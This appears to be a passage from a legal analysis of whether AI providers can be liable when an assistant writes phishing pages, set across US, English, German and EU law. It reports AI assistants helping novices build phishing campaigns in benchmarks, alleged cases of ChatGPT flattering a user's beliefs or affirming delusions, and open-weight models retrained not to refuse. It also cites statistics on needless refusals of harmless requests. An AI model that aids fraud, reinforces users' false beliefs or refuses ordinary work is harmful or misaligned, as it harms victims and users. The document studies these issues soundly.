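A criminal charge is harder to prove. Under American federal law, an accomplice must do something to further the crime and must intend it to succeed. Just Security compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified ads website, rewrote prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's rules. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. The courier FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after several official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. The dismissal shows how hard such cases are to prove, but it doesn't settle the law because prosecutors gave no reason for it.

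A general AI provider looks much more like FedEx. The Justice Department has also said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent generally shouldn't be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. Prosecutors would need evidence that the provider had tailored its product to criminals, for example by switching off a filter because phishers were profitable customers.

Knowledge in a large company is often scattered. One employee may read a bank's complaint about an account, another may see that a classifier flagged it, and a third may know that it pays with stolen cards. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew to decide whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. Later courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in this way to establish intent. If three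 employees each know one harmless-looking fact, it does not follow that any of them wants the fraud to succeed. An accomplice must have that intent, so prosecutors would normally have to prove that at least one person acting for the company had it.

Florida may test how far existing law goes. In April 2026 Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting. He said ChatGPT would face murder charges "if ChatGPT were a person" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). His office demanded OpenAI's policies on threats, its organisation charts and a list of employees who worked on ChatGPT. He also filed a civil suit against the company on 1 June, and the suit was continuing in late September (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new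 filing*, 2026).

In September, Uthmeier asked for a new law that would allow criminal penalties against companies whose AI systems take part in crimes, which suggests he isn't confident in existing law. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the penalties could include restitution to victims, which would matter more to Ana than a fine. His office hadn't published the full wording, so it isn't yet clear how much a company would have to know about a crime to be penalized.

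*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that English criminal law also requires an accessory to assist or encourage the crime intentionally, although very little encouragement can be enough. There are separate offences of making or supplying articles for fraud, which matter more to people who write phishing kits.

### Germany's joint-wrongdoer rule

In Germany, Ana could argue that the provider accepted the risk of fraud, even if it did not know for certain that fraud would result. Section 830 of the German Civil Code treats someone who intentionally helps another person commit a wrong as a joint wrongdoer, and each joint wrongdoer owes the victim the whole loss. Conditional intent is enough, which means that the helper sees that a crime may well result from their actions and accepts that outcome, even if they would prefer it not to happen.

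The Federal Court of Justice applied this to a service provider in 2010. German intermediaries had been selling options with fees so high that investors had almost no chance of a profit. The court held that an American broker could be liable as an accomplice if it gave an intermediary access to its online trading system while closing its eyes to an obviously abusive business. The broker didn't need to know about each investor.

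Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues examine what conditional intent means for AI in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026). They asked prosecutors and legal scholars to analyse hypothetical cases in which someone uses a model to make child abuse images. The experts concluded that missing or outdated safeguards may show that the person responsible for the model accepted the risk, while state-of-the-art safeguards make liability unlikely. Terms of use that forbid the crime do not protect the provider, and a prosecutor could even cite them as proof that the provider foresaw it. Safeguards must be up to date when a user downloads a model or, for a hosted assistant, at every request.

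German courts would probably be more lenient about web pages, which have many innocent uses. In criminal cases they protect people who do everyday work and merely think it possible that a customer will misuse it. The protection ends if the helper knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime, or if the risk is so obvious that continuing to help amounts to siding with the criminal. German criminal law can punish only individuals, but Ana could sue the company for damages if one of its managers had the necessary intent.

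A provider with good filters should therefore face about the same risk of liability in Germany as in New York. The risk would differ if the managers of an AI site builder saw phishing pages multiply and switched off the filter because it was annoying paying customers. If nobody at the company had looked at the novice's account, Ana would struggle in New York to prove that the company had actual knowledge of the fraud. A German court could hold the company liable because its managers had accepted that people like her would be defrauded.

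## Does an AI provider owe fraud victims a duty of care?

Negligence is a suitable claim for a victim who can't prove what the AI provider knew about the novice, because it depends on whether the provider took reasonable care. Ana would have to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. She would probably fail on duty and on the kind of loss in both New York and London, however weak the provider's filters were, because courts seldom make one party protect people from a stranger's crime and they restrict claims for pure economic loss. Few AI liability cases have reached the courts, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about guns, credit cards and scrapped ships.

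### Protecting people from a stranger's crime

In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that gun makers had marketed their products carelessly and let them reach criminals. New York's highest court held that the makers owed the victims no duty. It was concerned that the number of possible claimants was very large and that the guns had passed through several other businesses before reaching a criminal. An AI provider has more control over its users than a gun maker has over the people who get its guns, but the number of possible claimants is at least as large, since a phishing page can deceive anyone with a phone.

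American courts have also disagreed about whether a bank that carelessly helps an impostor owes the victim a duty of care. In Huggins v. Citibank (2003), a man alleged that banks had issued credit cards in his name to a thief without checking the thief's identity. South Carolina's highest court refused to recognise a duty because the banks had no real relationship with him. Alabama's highest court had recognised one in Patrick v. Union State Bank (1996), where a thief used a woman's stolen identification to open an account. That bank had the victim's name in front of it when it made the mistake, whereas the novice tells the assistant which bank's page to copy but doesn't mention Ana.

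An exception applies when the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), a patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A user's relationship with an AI assistant is much looser than a patient's with a therapist, and nothing in the novice's conversation identifies Ana. OpenAI has taken a similar position in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, denying that it had a duty to warn, according to Law360.

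Ana has a better argument that the provider helped create the danger. In Weirum v. RKO (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and a teenager racing to get there forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's highest court held the station liable because its broadcast had created the risk. The AI provider also did more than stand by, because its assistant wrote the page. But the station had encouraged its listeners to hurry, while nobody at the provider encouraged the novice to steal.

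A provider that knows an account belongs to a phisher is in a weaker legal position. American courts have long held people liable for handing something dangerous to a person they know will probably misuse it, such as car keys to a drunk. Keeping the phisher's account open looks rather similar. Ana may still lose, because courts developed these exceptions in cases about death and injury and may refuse to extend them to stolen money.

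English courts also start from the position that nobody has a duty to prevent a stranger's wrongdoing. They make exceptions for a defendant who has taken responsibility for protecting the victim, has control over the wrongdoer, or has created a source of danger. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), young offenders damaged a yacht while escaping from officers who had gone to bed. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty because its officers had custody of the boys. An AI provider's only control over the novice is the ability to cut off access to its own assistant.

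### The UK's legal statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body backed by the Ministry of Justice, has tried to predict how English courts will handle such claims. It consulted on a draft legal statement from 14 January to 13 February 2026 and published the final version on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement covers harm that nobody intended to cause through AI. It isn't law, but according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

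The Taskforce thinks the ordinary law of negligence can deal with AI. It says the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. That limit gives an AI provider little protection in Ana's case, because phishing is a well-known misuse of an assistant that writes web pages.

The statement's treatment of criminals helps the provider more. A knife manufacturer knows that some people will stab others with its knives, but it generally isn't liable because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. Legal IT Insider reports the same rule for AI developers, without exceptions. Freshfields describes exceptions where the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or where the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances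 would have to be for the developer to be liable.

The Taskforce also says it is "not impossible" that a developer could owe a duty for creating a source of danger, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The developer would have to release a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause certain types of harm. The Taskforce expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts that the knife comparison is as strong as the Taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread damage. It cites Begum v Maran (2021), in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to continue against a company involved in selling a ship for scrap. The company allegedly knew the ship would probably go to a yard in Bangladesh with dangerous working practices.

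The comparison is also a poor fit for a hosted assistant, because its provider can refuse the user's next request. The exception for misuse that the defendant should have prevented therefore matters more for a hosted assistant than for a knife or an open-weight model.

Another part of the statement could discourage providers from improving their safeguards. It suggests that a developer of an AI application is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has already issued updates to deal with risks. The owner of an AI site builder might wonder whether improving its phishing filter every month would make the company easier to sue. A&O Shearman thinks the incentive to update is probably stronger than the incentive to do nothing, since failing to update could itself be a breach and makes a loss more likely.

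### The problem with losing only money

Even if the provider owed some people a duty, that duty might not cover Ana's missing 10,000. In the English case Spartan Steel v Martin (1973), a contractor's workmen carelessly cut the cable that supplied a factory with electricity. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It couldn't recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches, because that loss didn't follow from damage to its property.

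The main exception is for a defendant who has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the claimant. Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, discussing the Taskforce's January draft, says that liability for economic harm generally depends on a "special relationship" of this kind. The exception has strict limits. In Customs and Excise v Barclays (2006), the tax authority served court orders on Barclays that froze two companies' accounts, and the bank carelessly let more than £2 million out. Although the bank knew exactly who would lose money by its mistake, the House of Lords found no duty, partly because the bank was acting under court orders and hadn't volunteered for the task. Ana is in a much weaker position because the provider had never heard of her.

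Ana's position would change if she had asked the same assistant whether the text message was genuine and it had wrongly reassured her. As a user who relied on its answer, she would have had some relationship with the provider before she lost the money, and she could try to sue for negligent misstatement. She would still have difficulty in England, where a court is unlikely, in the Taskforce's view, to treat the developer as the maker of a chatbot's statements to its users.

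American states differ more. New York's highest court took a strict view in 532 Madison Avenue v. Finlandia (2001), rejecting claims by businesses that lost customers when a partial building collapse closed the surrounding streets. New Jersey's highest court was more generous in People Express v. Consolidated Rail (1985). It let an airline sue for business lost after a chemical accident forced it out of its terminal, because the airline belonged to an identifiable group that the railway had reason to expect it would harm. Phishing victims hardly form such a group, since they can be anyone who receives a text.

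A bank that has refunded a customer may fit the New Jersey rule better than the customer does. In Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems (2013), banks sued a payment processor for negligence after hackers stole card data from it and the banks replaced cards and refunded fraudulent purchases. A federal appeals court applying New Jersey law let the claim go ahead because the processor knew which banks would bear the cost. Suppose an AI provider confirms that a user is copying the login page of Ben's bank but leaves that user's account open. The provider can easily identify the bank as a victim and should expect losses like its refund to Ben. In 2018, however, another appeals court applying Illinois and Missouri law rejected similar claims by banks against the supermarket chain Schnucks.

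### Two cases to watch

In Nippon Life v. OpenAI, a case in federal court in Chicago, a company also claims to have lost money because of what someone else did with an AI assistant. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She then allegedly dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

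In a complaint filed on 4 March, Nippon Life (2026) seeks about $300,000 from OpenAI for legal costs and expenses, plus $10 million in punitive damages. It accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. The complaint includes no negligence claim and doesn't explain why, but Illinois courts have generally barred negligence claims for purely economic loss since Moorman v. National Tank (1982).

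OpenAI has asked the judge to end the suit, arguing that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which knew about Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring. The case was still pending on 9 October, when Kalish wrote about it. Even if Nippon wins, the ruling won't establish that an AI provider owes bystanders a duty of care. Nippon's facts are also better than Ana's in one respect, because Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement and so identified the company that would suffer if she broke it.

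Florida's civil suit against OpenAI concerns violence, so the economic loss rule matters less there. A federal judge returned the suit to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 28 September, the state asked a court in Highlands County for an injunction (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The court had apparently not ruled on the request by early December.

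The state relies on consumer-protection law and also wants the court to treat ChatGPT as a public nuisance, a claim that Tom's Hardware highlights in *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a particular victim, so a victory would help Ana only indirectly.

The private suits over the university shooting are closer to a negligence claim. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that it isn't liable for someone's criminal use of factual information. Florida courts usually find a duty when the defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, a fairly generous test. They have also relaxed the economic loss rule. In 2010 Florida's highest court let commercial fishermen sue for income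 lost to pollution, and in 2013 it limited the rule to product liability cases. If the shooting victims establish that OpenAI had a duty, Ana would have a better chance in Florida than in New York. However, the fishermen won because they had a special interest in the polluted waters that the general public lacked.

### What would reasonable care require?

If Ana established that the provider owed her a duty of care, she would still have to show that its safeguards were worse than a reasonable provider's. Tests of rival assistants would be useful evidence, because a low refusal rate looks careless if a competitor's was much higher at the time.

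The security company Guardio ran such a comparison in *VibeScamming* (April 2025), testing whether ChatGPT, Claude and the AI site builder Lovable would help a beginner build a phishing campaign, including the fake page. ChatGPT scored 8 out of 10 for resistance, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8. The test closely resembles the novice's project, and the gap suggests that stronger safeguards were feasible. But the scores are Guardio's overall ratings, not refusal rates, and Guardio sells protection against scams.

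AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, measured refusals on 110 malicious tasks in eleven categories, including fraud. With no attempt to bypass the safeguards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of requests, GPT-4o about half, and Mistral Large 2 about 1%. These tasks were openly malicious, so a novice who poses as an honest business will probably meet fewer refusals.

For *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam* (Reuters, 2025), reporters worked with the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding to get scam emails aimed at older people from six assistants: Grok, ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Some refused at first. The team then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link. The team did not compare the emails with ones written by people, so the experiment shows that they worked but not that AI made them more effective.

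Providers have since replaced all these models, so the results are poor evidence of how often assistants refuse today. A court would need to know how the assistant behaved on the day the novice used it. If the provider had kept that version, an expert could run the novice's recorded requests through it several times.

A provider that refused every request for a login page would turn away honest businesses that need one. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) tested needless refusals with 250 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and GPT-4 about 6%. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al.), a larger test, found a correlation of 0.88 between how often models rejected harmful requests and how often they rejected harmless ones. A provider can probably reduce this trade-off, as GPT-4's result suggests, but is unlikely to eliminate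 it.

Account checks and monitoring have different drawbacks. If a provider required identification before its assistant would copy a brand, honest people without suitable documents would lose the feature, while some thieves would use stolen identities. Monitoring means reading private material. Dela Torre allegedly gave ChatGPT her lawyer's letters, and other users describe their health or finances. A duty to protect strangers from fraud would give providers a reason to examine such conversations more closely.

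American courts often weigh these costs with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

The classifier in the earlier example flagged 95 phishers and almost 10,000 honest users in a million requests. Suppose that each human review costs $2, each delay costs an honest user $5, and each phishing page costs its victims $1,000. The reviews would cost about $20,000 and the delays about $50,000, a total of $70,000. If the reviewers recognise all 95 phishers and the phishers then give up, the reviews prevent $95,000 in losses, and a provider that omits them is careless. If half of the phishers find another tool, the reviews prevent only $47,500 in losses, which is less than the $70,000 they cost. These figures are invented, but they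 illustrate why a court can't judge the safeguards without considering what phishers would do after a refusal.

### Would the fraud have happened anyway?

Ana must normally prove that she would still have her money if the provider had been careful. The provider will answer that the novice could have rented a phishing kit instead. That answer is weak against a claim for aiding and abetting but much stronger against a negligence claim, because Ana would have lost her money anyway if a refusal had only sent the novice to a kit seller.

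Ana could reply that the novice may not have known where to find a kit, or may have feared being cheated by the seller. A different tool might have taken longer to set up, so the text might have reached her on a day when she was less distracted. The provider could also argue that the novice would have asked another assistant, which is easier than finding a criminal supplier. A judge may be reluctant to accept that argument because every careless provider could make it, but it is still relevant to what would have happened.

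The usual standard of proof can produce a harsh result. Suppose 100 novices got phishing pages from a careless provider, and 40 would have given up if the assistant had refused. If each deceived one person, the carelessness caused 40 losses. But each victim could show only a 40% chance that a refusal would have saved them, so all 100 would lose unless they had better evidence about their own fraudster. If 60 novices would have given up, all 100 victims could win. Nippon avoids part of this problem by alleging in its complaint that Dela Torre couldn't have filed "at the same volume and frequency" without ChatGPT. An insurer that receives every filing can claim for the extra ones, but Ana can't use that argument because she lost her money to a single page.

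The Taskforce's final statement discusses ways to relax the test, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the statement added a section on "material contribution", which applies when several careless parties contribute to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. That doctrine wouldn't solve Ana's problem, because a kit seller whom the novice never contacted contributed nothing to her loss. In Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002), the House of Lords let workers with an asbestos-related cancer sue employers who had materially increased their risk, because science couldn't show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. English courts haven't applied that exception outside personal injury.

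The novice's decision to steal is another obstacle to liability, although American courts often hold that a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If a court decided that the provider should have guarded against phishing, it would be odd to excuse the provider because a user committed that crime.

### Which assistant wrote the page?

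Ana first has to identify the right company to sue. The finished page may contain a site builder's badge or the address of its server, but code that the novice copied from a chat window usually has no label. Programs that try to detect AI-written text are unreliable even on essays, and a short login form contains less text to analyze. The novice's phone or laptop would be much better evidence, if the police found it.

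The provider's records are the next best source. Ana's bank could save a copy of the page and ask a court to make the likely providers search their logs for it. English courts can order a company mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to disclose information, even if the company did nothing wrong. In the United States, Ana could sue the unknown fraudster as a "Doe" and ask for subpoenas. A match of several hundred unusual lines would be strong evidence, but a standard login form might match thousands of innocent accounts. The developer of an open-weight model would have no logs to search.

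Ana would also have to act quickly, because some providers erase a conversation within about a month of the user deleting it. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a court could draw inferences against a defendant, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, if the defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. That should help Ana if the provider deleted the logs after her bank asked for them, but much less if it deleted them under an ordinary privacy policy before anyone complained.

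## Is an assistant that writes phishing pages a defective product?

Product liability would let Ana sue the AI provider without proving that it was careless or knew about the novice. She wouldn't have to be its customer either, as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes can sue the carmaker. The assistant would have to count as a product, as software does under new EU rules and in the view of some American judges. Showing a defect would be harder, because the assistant competently wrote the page its user asked for. Even if Ana proved a defect, she would almost certainly not recover her 10,000, because product liability covers injuries and property damage, not money someone was tricked into sending.

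### Is an assistant a product in American law?

American courts developed strict liability for physical goods. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law, lists examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts usually refuse to treat words and ideas as products. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book wasn't a product. It added that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result its makers had designed it for. That remark doesn't help Ana much, since the assistant produced what the novice wanted.

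A chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, went further in May 2025 in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app. He died by suicide shortly after a last exchange with one of them. Character Technologies argued that the app was a service, so product liability didn't apply.

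The judge separated the app's design from its content. Garcia objected to some of the things the characters had told her son, but she also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, had no way to report problems and didn't let users exclude indecent material. The judge ruled that the app was a product "so far as" her claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". One precedent the judge cited was a 2022 Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. That victim had no relationship with the app's maker, just as Ana has none with the AI provider.

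Garcia's case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which treats the product question as still open. The judge had decided only that the claims could proceed, assuming the facts Garcia alleged were true. Lawyers disagree about how significant that ruling is. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says it confirms that courts are extending a design-centred approach from social media to AI. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

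Under the Garcia approach, Ana should complain about the assistant's design rather than the page, arguing that the provider built an assistant that copies a bank's login page for anyone who asks. The provider would answer that this is still a complaint about content, because the page's words and logo deceived her. Ana could reply that the judge in Garcia accepted a similar chain of events, in which harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's design. A phishing page is also partly a working tool, since its input box captures a visitor's code and sends it to a thief, whereas a mushroom book only informs its reader. That argument is stronger for Ben, who typed his code into such a box, than for Ana, who was persuaded by what she read.

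A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products.

### The ChatGPT cases

The largest group of American product claims against an AI provider is in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which discussed eight of the cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

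*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October and expected them to join the existing group. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Their suits mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. Most of the harms they describe are physical, but they also mention financial ones such as bad tax advice.

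Most of these plaintiffs are users or their families. A few cases resemble Ana's more closely because a user allegedly harmed someone else. One concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that her estate's suit joined the coordinated cases. In another, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), an anonymous woman accuses OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, the theory under which someone who gives car keys to a drunk person can be liable for the resulting harm.

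The woman appears to be the one whose ex-boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and didn't decide whether ChatGPT was defective. If courts let people harmed by someone else's use of an assistant bring product claims, Ana could use those rulings to answer the objection that she never used the assistant herself. But they wouldn't help with her kind of loss, because none of these victims is suing over stolen savings.

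California's courts may also prefer to decide such cases under negligence. In March 2026 a jury there found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the court in that case was unwilling to extend product liability to social media, and argues that California should change its law.

### How can it be defective if it works?

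The law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Ana can't allege a manufacturing defect, where one item differs from the maker's plan, like a cracked bottle. A warning would be useless, since the novice already knows that phishing is a crime and the provider has no way to reach Ana. Her claim therefore has to be about design, which American courts assess using two main tests.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. California lets claimants use either test. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), once the claimant there shows that the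 design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The tests can give different results for a product that works perfectly. In Perkins v. Wilkinson Sword (1998), a case about a disposable lighter and a fire, Ohio's highest court said that a lighter without a child-resistant mechanism could fail the risk-utility test even if it met the expectations of the adults it was made for. Ana would similarly argue that the assistant writes good web pages, as its users expect, but lacks a safeguard that would protect other people.

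The provider would prefer to compare its assistant to a gun. In Kelley v. R.G. Industries (1985), a grocery worker shot by a robber sued the handgun's maker. Maryland's highest court held that a handgun isn't defective merely because a criminal fires it at someone. People expect a gun to fire bullets, and the court thought the risk-utility test applied only when something had gone wrong with a product. It did allow claims over cheap, badly made handguns that it considered useful mainly for crime, but the state legislature later abolished those claims.

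A general assistant is more like the lighter than the gun in one respect, because a provider can add a safeguard without ruining the product for honest users. A gun that wouldn't fire at people would be useless for self-defence, but an assistant that refused to copy bank login pages could still write millions of other pages. The lighter comparison is weaker in that a phisher sets out to defeat the safeguard, while a child playing with a lighter doesn't.

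### What safer design could Ana propose?

Ana would need to describe a design the provider could have used and show that it would probably have prevented her loss. It isn't enough for her to say that the provider should have stopped phishing.

Before copying a named bank's page, the assistant could ask for proof of ownership by having the user place a short code on the bank's existing website, which only someone with access to that site could do. Website owners already prove control of an address this way. A contractor working for the bank could ask a colleague there to place the code, but a student or a security trainer would have no way to do so. A novice could also avoid the check by asking for a page for an invented bank and then changing the name and logo, which takes hardly any skill.

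Another design could have the assistant examine what the code does and refuse to write a form that sends passwords or one-time codes to an anonymous chat account or a free email address. Few honest businesses need such a form, so the safeguard would rarely get in their way. It might have protected Ben, whose loss depended on the form, but probably not Ana, because the page only had to frighten her into logging in to her real bank. A lawyer acting for both of them might therefore need to propose two different designs.

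A site builder has a better option, since it can check a page when the customer publishes it. It could compare new pages with those of well-known banks and hold close copies for review. The page's address would help it recognise a bank's genuine project. This check also catches a page that the customer altered after the AI wrote it. A provider whose assistant only supplies code for the user to copy can't do this.

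Courts don't expect a safeguard to defeat every criminal. In Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson (1988), a woman died after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. A federal judge in New York rejected the claim that the packaging was defective, because it had three tamper-resistant features, more than the regulations required, and a determined poisoner could have beaten any package. An AI provider with several working filters would rely on that reasoning if a clever phisher got past them, but it would be much less useful to a provider with no filter for bank pages.

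Users can also remove safeguards. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety guard of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand was injured. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker wasn't liable because it had sold the machine in a safe condition. The developer of an open-weight model could make the same argument if the novice used a version that somebody had retrained not to refuse. Ana could answer that a safeguard anyone can remove in an afternoon was poorly designed.

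Strict liability saves Ana less work than she might expect, because the arguments about alternative designs are close to those about reasonable care in a negligence claim. But she does not have to prove what the provider's staff knew, and in California the provider bears much of the burden of proof.

These arguments don't solve the problem that Ana's loss is financial. The Restatement's rule covers physical harm to people and their property, and the economic loss rule generally bars product liability claims for purely financial loss. In Florida, the economic loss rule now applies only to product liability cases, so calling the assistant a product would hurt Ana's case by imposing a limit she could avoid in a negligence claim.

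### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", so neither the old rules nor the new ones covered products launched on the 9th. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that the EU has since corrected the date.

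The directive expressly makes software a product, whether people install it or use it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A free assistant also counts if the company supplies it in the course of business, although non-commercial open-source software is excluded. Information isn't a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". The page that the assistant wrote for the novice, and that deceived Ana, may be only source code under this rule, so she would have to claim that the assistant itself was defective.

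An assistant that was already on the market before the start date generally stays under the 1985 rules, but it becomes a new product if the provider substantially modifies it. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the assistant's performance, purpose or type in a way the provider's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and it creates a new danger or increases an existing one. Removing a phishing filter might qualify, but a routine correction wouldn't. Replacing the underlying model with a much more capable one is harder to classify, because the provider will say it always planned upgrades.

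A provider that can still update its assistant also remains responsible for it after launch. Suppose the assistant refuses to copy bank pages in January, but an update in March accidentally weakens the filter. The provider can't escape liability by proving that the assistant was safe in January.

### Does foreseeable use include crime?

A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and its reasonably foreseeable use. It can't find a product defective solely because a better one exists, so Ana would need to show more than that a rival assistant has a stricter filter.

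The directive's recitals suggest a narrower meaning of "foreseeable" than the ordinary one, which would cover phishing. Under them, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or the behaviour of children. Another recital, about when a court should presume a defect, refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and the novice's behaviour was predictable but not lawful.

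Ana can point out that, under the directive, a product can be defective because it is vulnerable to hackers, even though hackers break the law. If a thief opens a smart lock through a flaw in its software, the thief's crime doesn't excuse the manufacturer. But the lock's owner bought it to keep thieves out, whereas the assistant's own user is the criminal, and the assistant did what he wanted. A court could extend the reasoning about the lock to the assistant, but the directive doesn't require it to.

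A provider could also argue that a missing phishing filter isn't a "safety" failing in the directive's sense. The directive's stated purpose in assessing defects is to protect people's health and property, and a missing filter mainly endangers their money.

### Evidence and presumptions

If Ana could get past these objections, the directive would help her prove her case. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The provider might have to hand over the novice's conversation, its test results on phishing requests and its filter settings on that day. The court can also require the provider to present technical material in a form people can understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets and other users' private information.

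Ana can't use this rule to find out which assistant wrote the page, because it applies only to a defendant she has already sued. The directive leaves pre-trial and third-party disclosure to national law.

She would also benefit from presumptions, which the provider could try to disprove. A court must presume that the assistant was defective in any of these situations:

1. The provider fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
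2. The assistant broke a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent the kind of damage Ana suffered.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court would presume the assistant defective if the provider withheld its logs when required to disclose them. It would also presume a defect if the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, but the victim would have to find such a rule. The directive's third ground, an obvious malfunction, wouldn't apply because an assistant that competently wrote a requested page didn't malfunction.

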